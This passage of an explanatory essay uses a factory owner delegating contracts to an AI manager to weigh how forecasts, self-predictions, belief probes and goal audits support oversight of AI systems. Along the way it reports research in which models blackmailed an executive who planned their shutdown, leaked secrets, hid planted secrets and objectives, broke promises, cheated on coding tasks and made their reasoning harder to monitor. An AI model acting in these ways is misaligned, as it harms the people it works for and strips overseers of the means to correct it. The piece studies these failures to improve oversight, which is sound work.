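This uses up the time she hoped to save. If the manager proposes 200 contracts a day and she spends five minutes on each, she needs almost 17 hours a day. She could instead let the manager sign contracts without her approval. She would then review its decisions afterwards and retrain it whenever she disliked one. How safe this is depends on how much damage the manager can do before the retraining takes effect.

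### When mistakes are small and reversible

Paul Christiano set out the favourable conditions in his 2021 post *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI.

Suppose a new kind of supplier appears in March and the manager overpays. The owner gives those contracts low ratings, and after retraining, the manager has stopped overpaying by April. Nobody had to foresee the supplier, because the manager trains on decisions as they come up.

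Christiano puts this into numbers. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost compared with the best alternative, *k* the number of decisions by which retraining lags behind, and T the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to lose no more than a constant multiple of this amount, compared with an AI that always decides as its owner would want:

ρ × *k* × √T

Suppose ρ is 100 units of money and *k* is 24. The manager can then do at most 2,400 units of damage before retraining catches up. Ignoring the constant, the limit over 10,000 contracts is 240,000 units, or 24 per contract. The limit per contract keeps shrinking as the number of contracts grows, and over a million contracts it is 2.4 units. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks and says the experiments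 he knows of broadly agree.

He measures each decision by what it would lead to if the AI behaved well *from then on*. Suppose the manager buys 500 litres of solvent. The owner gives the purchase a good mark because it would be a good one if the manager stored the solvent properly. If the manager later pours the solvent into the river, she gives the bad mark to the pouring. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, so the owner can judge today's purchase without knowing what the manager wants to do with the solvent.

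But she must be able to catch the later step or recover from it. A single contract might sell the factory, or give the manager control of the system that records her marks. If the factory is worth 10 million, ρ is 10 million, and the limit is far more than she owns. Christiano's conditions rule this out by requiring that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had made contact with each other only days earlier, so a monthly review would have come too late.

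A check before each action could still stop a decisive step if the predictor detected it. If the predictor missed it, the owner would have no later chance to intervene.

Repeated checks can also miss slow harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. Things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understood. The owner would approve each piece, and retraining would teach the manager to produce more of them. Repeated checks therefore need the same honest answers about consequences as a single check, and Christiano suspects that a good training objective requires "knowing what the model knows". But a reader who later reviewed the post thought existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, though without expecting a formal proof.

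### Judgements that stop when training stops

All of this assumes that the owner keeps judging the manager after it starts work. Christiano and colleagues would let developers use people's scores either in a search, where the score decides which new plan goes ahead, or only as a reward in training, after which the AI may act without being scored again.

Suppose the owner trains two managers on 10,000 practice contracts and both get perfect marks. One turns down poisonous solvents because people would fall ill, and the other because the owner would mark it down for using them. Once the owner stops marking, the second manager no longer has a reason to refuse. The Cakey scheme runs the same risk at its last stage, as ARC acknowledges in its report. True forecasts don't help, because nobody consults them after training.

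Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might treat such an AI as they would treat Cakey, and extract its knowledge instead of putting it in charge. The owner would then get very good advice about solvents from the AI, but would still sign the contracts.

### Asking what the AI could do

If she does want to delegate, she can stop asking what the manager *will* do and ask what it *could* do. A policy, in this sense, is a rule that settles what an agent does in every situation it might meet. Write π for a policy that the manager could follow once it has its authority. The stricter rule is:

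Carry out plan *a* only if P(H | *a*, π) ≤ ε for every π open to the manager

Whatever goal the manager has, it will follow one of these policies, so its risk cannot be higher than the highest risk on the list. The stricter rule therefore limits the risk under each possible goal, while the earlier rule limited only the average across them. The predictor also no longer has to estimate how likely each goal is.

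Take the signing authority again, with a limit of 1%. Suppose a loyal manager carries a risk of 0.1%, the predictor gives disloyalty a probability of 1%, and a disloyal manager does the worst it can. The owner considers three versions of the authority:

| Authority | Yearly saving with a loyal manager | Average risk | Highest risk under any policy | Earlier rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
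| Any contract | 1,000 | 0.7% | 60% | Approve | Reject |
| Up to 50,000 a month, any supplier | 600 | 0.18% | 8% | Approve | Reject |
| Up to 2,000 a month, approved suppliers, no chemicals | 40 | 0.1% | 0.6% | Approve | Approve |

The stricter rule rejects the first version no matter how sure the predictor is that the manager is loyal, and it accepts the last version even if the manager is certainly disloyal. If 1,000 factories ran copies of a disloyal manager, about six would suffer serious harm under the low cap, compared with 600 under full authority.

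That figure assumes the copies act separately. Together they could spend 2 million a month, perhaps with the same supplier, so the owners would have to count joint plans among the copies' possible policies. They would also have to include persuading the accountant to raise the cap, or hiring somebody to build another AI. The predictor needs to know the manager's abilities, though not its goals, and it will underestimate the highest risk if the manager can think of a plan that the predictor can't.

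The manager may not know its own abilities well either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. The conference version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reports that every model tested was overconfident and that most were only somewhat better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. Under the owner's rule, overconfidence at least errs toward caution, because a manager that overrates its abilities will make its authority look more dangerous than it is. But the owner couldn't use such answers to decide which contracts to take off the list.

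The rule's main drawback, shown in the savings column, is that the cap that makes a disloyal manager harmless also gives up 960 of the 1,000 units a loyal one would save. This will often happen, because a manager could abuse the same powers that make it useful. For example, a buyer who can accept a good offer within the hour can accept a harmful one just as quickly. Most human managers would also fail the test, since anyone who can sign for a company could probably ruin it. Companies appoint them because they have some reason to trust them.

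She might relax the rule by ignoring policies that no sensible manager would follow. But to decide which policies to ignore, she would need to know what this manager is likely to want, so she would again be judging its goals.

The rule may work better when combined with repeated checks. Christiano's ρ is also a worst-case number, the most harm that one decision can do. A cap lowers ρ, which helps create the low-stakes conditions under which later correction works. The owner could start with the low cap, review the contracts every month, and add suppliers to the list one at a time. She would get more of the savings over the years, as long as each addition left every possible policy within her limit.

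### Asking the AI to predict itself

The remaining hope is that the manager can predict its own conduct. The owner's predictor could only average over loyal and disloyal managers, whereas a manager that knew itself and was honest could tell her the risk it posed.

Felix Binder and colleagues reported early evidence for such self-knowledge in 2024. They fine-tuned language models on facts about their own behaviour, then asked them about hypothetical cases, such as whether the model would choose the wealth-seeking answer if somebody asked whether to charge customers for software updates. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts could, which suggested "privileged access" to their own tendencies.

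Other researchers doubt that explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in ways that make one a poor judge of the other, even if neither can introspect. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues compared what 21 models said about strings of words with the probabilities the models gave those strings. They attributed the matches to general similarity between models, with each model being most similar to itself.

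In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey takes a middle view. He thinks models do predict themselves better, because they can draw on the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing. He also describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would apply, and all of them did only slightly better than chance. The owner wouldn't mind how her manager arrived at a good forecast, but this result would worry her. If two goals lead to the same decision in every familiar case, she needs to know which one the manager will follow when they lead to different decisions.

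In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that some models fine-tuned to follow a policy never stated in the training examples could describe that policy. A model trained on insecure programs could output "The code I write is insecure". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that such models could describe their attitude to risk and the hidden triggers that set off a trained behaviour.

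*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) extends this to broadly harmful models. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code or trivia, can make a model malicious in general. In a test of their intentions, models trained on faulty trivia averaged 0.92 for choosing harmful options, while those trained on faulty code averaged 0.19. The trivia models also rated themselves as more harmful, at 0.62 compared with 0.36. These self-ratings correlated strongly with separate measurements of the models' harmfulness. So a model may be able to report a strong disposition it recently acquired in training, at least when it has no reason to hide it.

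### How well do models foresee their own misconduct?

Beyond a general confession, an owner usually needs to know in which situations this manager would misbehave, and how often. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The count treats versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. The nine sets of tests covered bias, flattery, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and the conduct of agents, among other things.

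In each set, they measured how often a model did something under different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. For example, they measured how often Llama-3.3-70B abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. The model predicted 0% for every subject. Averaging how often *other* models gave way produced a ranking of the subjects that correlated with Llama's real behaviour at 0.37, without asking Llama anything. (A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 means there is no such relation.)

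Across all the tests, models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did when they were given only a description of the situation. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw their own record under other conditions, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models seem to predict themselves by applying a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

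Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general made one consistent difference. Where a high rate was harmful, models that had only a description forecast a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower on average, enough to turn a 25% forecast into 10%. If the factory manager says that it would never buy an untested solvent, the owner should probably give that claim little weight.

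Misconduct by agents is the case closest to the manager's problem. Blandfort and Pawar used two tests of whether an agent keeps to a company's policies. Models behaved very differently from one another on these tests, so accurate self-forecasts would have varied widely too. Yet even with the exact test materials, the correlations between forecast and behavior were only 0.11 and 0.22. These forecasts were harder than the others because the model saw only the opening of each task and had to imagine the rest, as the manager must in January.

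Blandfort and Pawar also used scenarios that Anthropic had designed in 2025. In them, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model working for an imaginary company could read sensitive information and send emails by itself. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, though they did well on ordinary safety tests. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own conduct in these scenarios correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Predictions based on running the models in newly invented scenarios of the same kind correlated at 0.56, but that method did poorly on most of the other tests and averaged only 0.14 over the whole set.

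The newer models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than the small ones. That comparison covers only four tests without agents, partly because the newest models misbehaved too rarely on some of the other tests to give a pattern worth predicting. They may be safer, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Blandfort and Pawar also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know what it would do from one that won't say.

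Part of the explanation may be that models don't always act on what they know. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents correctly answered more than 98% of questions about whether an action was dangerous, such as running a command that deletes every file on a computer. But when carrying out tasks, they avoided such actions less than 26% of the time. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' stated preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no sign that those preferences affected their performance on complex agent tasks.

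Promises are also a kind of self-forecast. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents playing strategic games announced what they would do and often did something else. The researchers examined the agents' written reasoning for 20,428 broken promises and graded how much awareness of deceiving anyone it showed. For most models, the reasoning showed little awareness in the majority of cases. An agent like that could make a promise with no plan to break it, then break it later because doing so was to its advantage.

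Developers could train a model to forecast its own behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own conduct. The forecasts improved for the kind of behaviour in the records, but not broadly for other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so each model's forecasts partly described how it had behaved before the training. If the owner retrained her manager on its contracts from last year, she could get a fairly good account of how it behaved before the retraining rather than how it behaves now.

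She may do better with an outside forecaster. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* describes a method for observing a model in five to ten scenarios and predicting its behaviour in others. On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour. That is useful for games like those the researchers observed, but a manager running a real factory may meet situations that nobody has tried.

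### Is a forecast of conduct a reading of the goal?

If the manager's self-forecasts became accurate, the owner could learn from them what it was going to do, and it might seem that she had read its goal after all.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a definition that helps here. A model's forecast of itself starts from its policy π and a situation *s*, and estimates the average value of some property *g* of what it will go on to do:

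*f*(π, *s*) = the expected value of *g*, if the model follows π from *s*

For the owner, *s* is the start of a year with signing authority, and *g* is 1 if somebody is seriously harmed and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a single number, and a manager that cares about the painters might give the same 0.1% as one that fears a lawsuit. The owner could therefore approve the plan without learning which kind she had. In this sense, the forecast isn't a reading of the goal, and the substitution argument still holds.

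She also learns only about the situations she asks about. She could put 200 cases to the manager, and both kinds of manager might refuse the poisonous solvent in all 200 because a court could trace every purchase. They would differ in a case where no court could, but she would have to think to ask about it. If she somehow had true answers about every property in every situation, she would know the manager's whole policy, and she would learn nothing more about its conduct from its goal. A goal would describe that policy much more briefly and would cover the cases she forgot.

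A forecast for a year of unfamiliar offers depends on the goal or habits the manager brings to each one, so the forecaster must know more about these than she does.

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that today's models don't have this information in a form they could report. Training can teach a model to describe its answer to one question because the answer exists in the computation that produces it. But no single computation represents the model's tendency across thousands of situations, which exists only in how its weights respond to each of them. If that is right, even an honest reporter reading the manager's thoughts in January would find no forecast of the manager's year to translate. Somebody would have to work out the forecast by running the manager through many possible years or by finding what in its weights makes its choices consistent.

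## How well can predictions and goals be read today, and what would reading goals add?

The manager may have no readable forecast of its own year, but it does have beliefs about the factory and may have a goal. Researchers have tried to read beliefs and goals from language models, usually by planting a fact or a goal in a model, training the model to hide it, and checking whether someone who doesn't know it can find it.

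### Early attempts to read beliefs

If the owner asks the manager what it believes, it may give a wrong answer even if it isn't hiding anything, because the model learned from people who often write false things. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the true one.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs without anyone supplying the right answers. It takes a statement and its opposite, such as "the air is clean" and "the air is not clean", and records the network's internal activity for each. It then looks for a way of turning that activity into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that keeps this penalty small across many such pairs:

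(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term grows if the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second grows if neither is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Nobody labels the statements, so labeling mistakes don't get into the training. However, the answers a person would believe about the air are also consistent and confident, so the search could find the human simulator's answers instead of the model's own.

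In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. Probes trained on the Alice prompts could usually still find the right answer in the model's activations when it gave the wrong answer to a Bob prompt.

In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built benchmarks that resemble ARC's diamond problem. Each case has several measurements of whether an outcome happened, and sometimes they all indicate that it did when it didn't. The task is to identify those cases using reliable labels only for easier cases.

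### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing what it was. The third gave advice that fitted the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and had to guess the secret after being told what kind of secret to look for.

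The most successful methods were to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or to have it write the user's next message. Neither required looking inside the model. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the instruction and the gender, but mostly failed with the secret word.

Tools that decode internal activity helped less. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the secret was present in its activity only some of the time. Similarly, if the owner's question doesn't make the predictor compute what will happen to the air, the predictor's activity may contain nothing about the air for the factory's reporter to find.

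How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without any unrelated conversation, and the internal tools did unrealistically well. They corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. Each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and they warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a network.

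### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read unspoken concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a network, they calculate how a small change in its activity would affect the final layer's activity, both at that point in the text and later. They average this over 1,000 texts:

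J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here *h* is the internal activity, and J is a table of numbers that converts one layer's activity into its typical effect on the last layer. The method uses them to produce a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say at some point, though the model may never say them.

In one test of the lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a scenario where it could read a company's emails. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed the words "leverage" and "threatening". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

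The researchers then removed the internal directions for about 30 test-related words. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The belief that the situation was fake had therefore been helping to keep the model from attempting blackmail. A correct readout alone would be weaker evidence of this, because a probe can recover information that a model never uses.

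The lens can't show how the words fit together. If it showed "painters", "fumes" and "stop", the manager might be planning to stop the fumes or to stop the painters from complaining about them. It also reads only concepts that have a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised computations can bypass the representations the lens reads, so they don't claim that monitoring those representations is enough to catch a harmful plan.

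An easier method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The trade news site Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

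OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Still, the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline on the standard tests too. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Telling a lie from an honest denial

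To test whether a model is lying, researchers need to know what it believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, say that a model believes a statement if any of these is true:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and denies it only under pressure.
- The model did well in training that it could have done well in only by taking the statement to be true.

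The researchers collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier, and trained probes to recognise these falsehoods from models' internal activity. Their most flexible probe is a small network that combines activity from six layers and many positions in the text. At the end of a conversation, they asked the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supplied first "Yes" and then "No" as its answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

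In the hardest test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained one to have the goal, so it was lying, and the other was telling the truth. The researchers removed the written reasoning so the two sets of conversations had the same structure. Given a random lie and a random honest denial, the probe scored the lie higher 99.5% of the time. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

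This is the best evidence so far that a reading can distinguish a model's beliefs from its statements. But most of the training conversations were artificial, and very few included reasoning. The method also isn't designed to detect statements that are true but misleading, so it would not flag a manager that said "the gauge read 5 ppm all night" after altering the gauge.

### Has anyone read a forecast?

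The closest thing to ARC's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. In principle, the owner could give it the predictor's activity and ask about the painters. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle trained on about a million examples. Its training tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text around the recorded activity.

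Oracles are not yet reliable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles produce fabricated and vague answers. Oracles are also hard to test, since an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was processing and answer from that. The researchers made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a more worrying failure, in which an oracle given extra training on a model's activity could no longer detect the concept it was supposed to reveal.

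These experiments on reading beliefs test whether anyone can extract what a model knows about facts that already hold, such as the right answer to a question, a secret word, the user's gender, or whether the model has just lied. None of them tests whether anyone can extract a model's forecast of what its own actions will cause. The measurement-tampering benchmarks come closest in one way, because they separate an outcome from the evidence for it, but the model didn't choose to cause that outcome.

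In another way, the Jacobian lens comes nearest to reading predicted consequences. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, it showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the model began its reply. Those words look like a judgement about what the dose will do, but taking it was the user's action, not the model's. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" shows that the model was considering a threat, but not what it expected to happen if it made one. The self-prediction experiments asked models ordinary questions instead of reading their internals, and the questions were about what the models would do, not what would happen as a result.

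The evidence is encouraging for reading what a model believes about the paint shop's air now, but it has little bearing on whether we can read what the model predicts for tonight's air if the owner approves the plan. The model might represent a forecast much as it represents a present fact. But a forecast depends on many steps that haven't happened, and the model may never combine them in one place where a probe could find them.

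### Finding a planted objective

Researchers have also planted goals in models and asked others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers in training, have a long list of odd preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these preferences while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

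*AuditBench* tests automated investigators on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one behaviour in each of 56 models. The 14 behaviours they used include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and a wish to make users emotionally attached. They trained some models on demonstrations of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained every model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

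| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus many openings written by another model for the target to continue | 51.6% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus many raw texts written by another model for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Tools for looking inside the models helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-only methods. Sometimes the agent misread good evidence. For example, it concluded that a model was a flatterer from summaries that described the model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on. A tool meant to make models more honest did harm by leading them to confess to faults they didn't have.

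Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. An owner who doesn't know how her manager got its goal can't tell which rate is closer to her own chance of success.

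In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on to make any of these copies report what it had learned. With the add-on attached to the *AuditBench* models, an investigator succeeded 59% of the time. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* now reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the advantage may be very small.

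They also tried it on a copy of Marks's model. With the add-on, the model revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours in 100 questions, compared with two without it. But it never said that it was trying to score well with reward models, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviours. An auditor who knew of the 16 could watch for them, for example by checking recipes for chocolate, but would have no warning of the other 36. If she had known the aim, she would have expected similar behaviour wherever a reward model had a weakness.

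Gurnee and colleagues got closer to that aim. At the start of this model's answers, their lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared when the lens was used on a version of the model without the planted objective. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. Somebody who didn't would see them among many ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and would still have to guess the model's goal.

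The probe in *Telling FIBS* needs a guess too, because it tests whether the model is lying when it denies a particular goal. If an investigator has produced ten guesses, the owner could ask the model about each one and use the probe to see which denials look like lies. If nine guesses are wrong and the probe flags 3% of honest denials, the chance of any false alarm is about 24%, assuming the errors are independent, so the list of flagged guesses would be short enough to investigate.

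This test checks whether the model believes what it says about itself, so it infers the model's goal from a belief. Someone who could reliably extract a model's beliefs would also learn its goal if the model knew it.

### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

Most of these experiments used goals that researchers had added to a finished model through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of the network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop across more of it. Many of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals. A habit of flattering users shows in almost every conversation, but a model waiting for a chance to take over a factory may give no sign of it for a year.

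Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on to report what changed when somebody fine-tuned a model. It reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers planted them after training the add-on, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviours were already in the original model. The lower rates may be more relevant to reading goals, because a goal that developed during a model's main training would also be in the original model.

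The closest thing to a goal that developed during training comes from a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers first gave it documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways it hadn't been trained to. Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding requests to compare the model at four stages of training. With the lens, they found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the model at all three stages after it was given the documents, and essentially none at the stage before.

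But these words appeared before reinforcement learning began, so they came from the documents alone. Reinforcement learning on coding then strengthened them, and later safety training partly weakened them. The result therefore doesn't show that the lens can find a goal that reinforcement learning created. The words also describe a way of acting, not a goal. And they disappeared on questions unrelated to coding, so an auditor who asked only about holidays would have missed them.

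### What the owner would gain from knowing the goal

If these methods improve and the owner can read her manager's goal, it would help her most in situations she never thought to ask about. In January, she didn't ask what the manager would do if a supplier offered cheap solvent with undetectable fumes. If she knew that the manager cared about the painters themselves, she could expect it to investigate. If she knew that it cared only about its recorded safety figures, she could expect trouble from any hazard that isn't recorded.

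The benefit can also be put in numbers. A disloyal manager with signing authority carried a 60% risk of serious harm and a loyal one 0.1%, and the owner refused because the predictor couldn't tell which she had. Suppose she now asks the manager whether it is disloyal. It says no, and a probe as accurate as the one in *Telling FIBS* judges the denial:

| Result | How often | Probability that the manager is disloyal | Reported risk | Owner's decision |
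|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 5% | 3.1% | Reject |
| The denial looks honest | 92% | 0.3% | 0.3% | Approve |
| The denial looks like a lie | 8% | 62% | 37% | Reject |

By asking one extra question, she can usually grant an authority that she would have refused based on forecasts alone. She would have lost nearly all the savings under the stricter rule, which requires every possible policy to be safe.

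But the gain depends on the probe working as well on unplanted goals as on planted ones. If it caught only half the lies, the risk after an honest-looking denial would still be 1.7%, and she should refuse. "Disloyal" also covers many goals, and a manager that wanted to build up a private store of computers might not consider that disloyal, so its denial would be sincere.

Knowing the manager's goals would also help her with effects that she can't evaluate. When the lights flickered and the accountant approved a purchase, an honest reporter could only call it chance. If she knew that the manager wanted the purchase for its own purposes, she would have a reason to suspect the flicker, even without understanding how it affected the accountant. Likewise, she can't judge a plan that will create unfamiliar forms of life, but she might trust it more if she knew that the manager wanted to avoid causing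 any creature to suffer and would keep looking for signs of suffering.

Reading the goal becomes useful again when the planner has information the predictor lacks. In the example with 10,000 plans, the forecasts were wrong about exactly the five plans that a malicious planner would choose from, so the forecasts couldn't have exposed the planner, but reading its goal might have.

### Why a known goal might not be enough

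The AI may have no single goal to read. In the factory, low costs have always gone together with reports that please the owner, and perhaps nothing in the AI's network determines which it would choose if it could have only one. It might favour low costs in some situations and pleasing reports in others, depending on details that nobody planned. A tool that reported "it wants low costs" would then give the owner false confidence, even if that was the best short description available.

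Predictions have this problem too. Friedl and colleagues, who proved that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, also note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. But if a belief about the air is muddled, the owner can use another predictor or buy a better gauge. Her manager's goal exists only in the manager, so if it is indeterminate, she has no other source to consult.

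Goals can also change. Retraining the manager every month could alter its goals, and the signs of deception in the cheating model grew and shrank as its training continued. The owner could read the manager's goals again after each round of retraining, but she would find it harder to keep up with changes that happen while it works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adopted that goal only after making contact with each other, so reading their goals at the start might have revealed nothing wrong.

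A good goal also doesn't prevent mistakes. In the earlier example, the manager chose to switch off the paint shop's fans because it predicted only a 1% chance that the painters would fall ill, though its goal gave great weight to their health. If the true chance was 90%, reading that goal would have reassured the owner when she needed a more accurate forecast of the air, and the painters would very likely have fallen ill.

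An overseer can't tell what a goal will lead to, even if it is perfectly described. "Keep the painters healthy" might lead one manager to buy better masks and another to lock the painters in at night so that they get enough sleep. To find out which, she has to ask for the consequences. She could therefore hardly manage without forecasts, though she might sometimes not need to know the goal.

### Where both readings would help

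If a plan is short and fully specified, such as running the fans at half speed until six, the owner doesn't need to know the planner's goal as long as the predictor is at least as well informed as the planner. The more a plan leaves open, the more she gains from knowing the goal.

Knowing the manager's goal can also help her choose what to ask. Ten of the plan's 10,000 effects were unacceptable, and she had time to ask about only 200, so random questions gave her an 18% chance of finding any of the ten. Suppose an audit suggests that the manager wants more computers, and only 400 of the effects involve money or equipment. If all ten bad effects are among those 400, asking about 200 of them gives her a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. The audit can be useful without being certain. If it is wrong, she wastes some questions but can still reject the plan based on the answers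 she gets.

Forecasts can correct a reading of the goal in the same way. If an audit finds that the manager is loyal but the forecast is that the factory will be bankrupt by December, either the manager is making a mistake or the audit or the forecast is wrong. She should find out which before signing anything.

How much safety the owner gains from using both the forecasts and the audit depends on whether they miss the same plans. Suppose the forecasts miss one dangerous plan in ten and the audit misses four in ten. If the failures are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous plans get past both. If the audit misses every plan that the forecasts miss, 10% still get through, and the audit adds refusals without making her any safer. The two are more likely to miss the same plans if one reporter answers both kinds of question, because a reporter that reports what the owner would believe about the air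 will probably do the same about the manager. She would do better to get her forecasts from a separate predictor and have people who never see them investigate the manager's goal.
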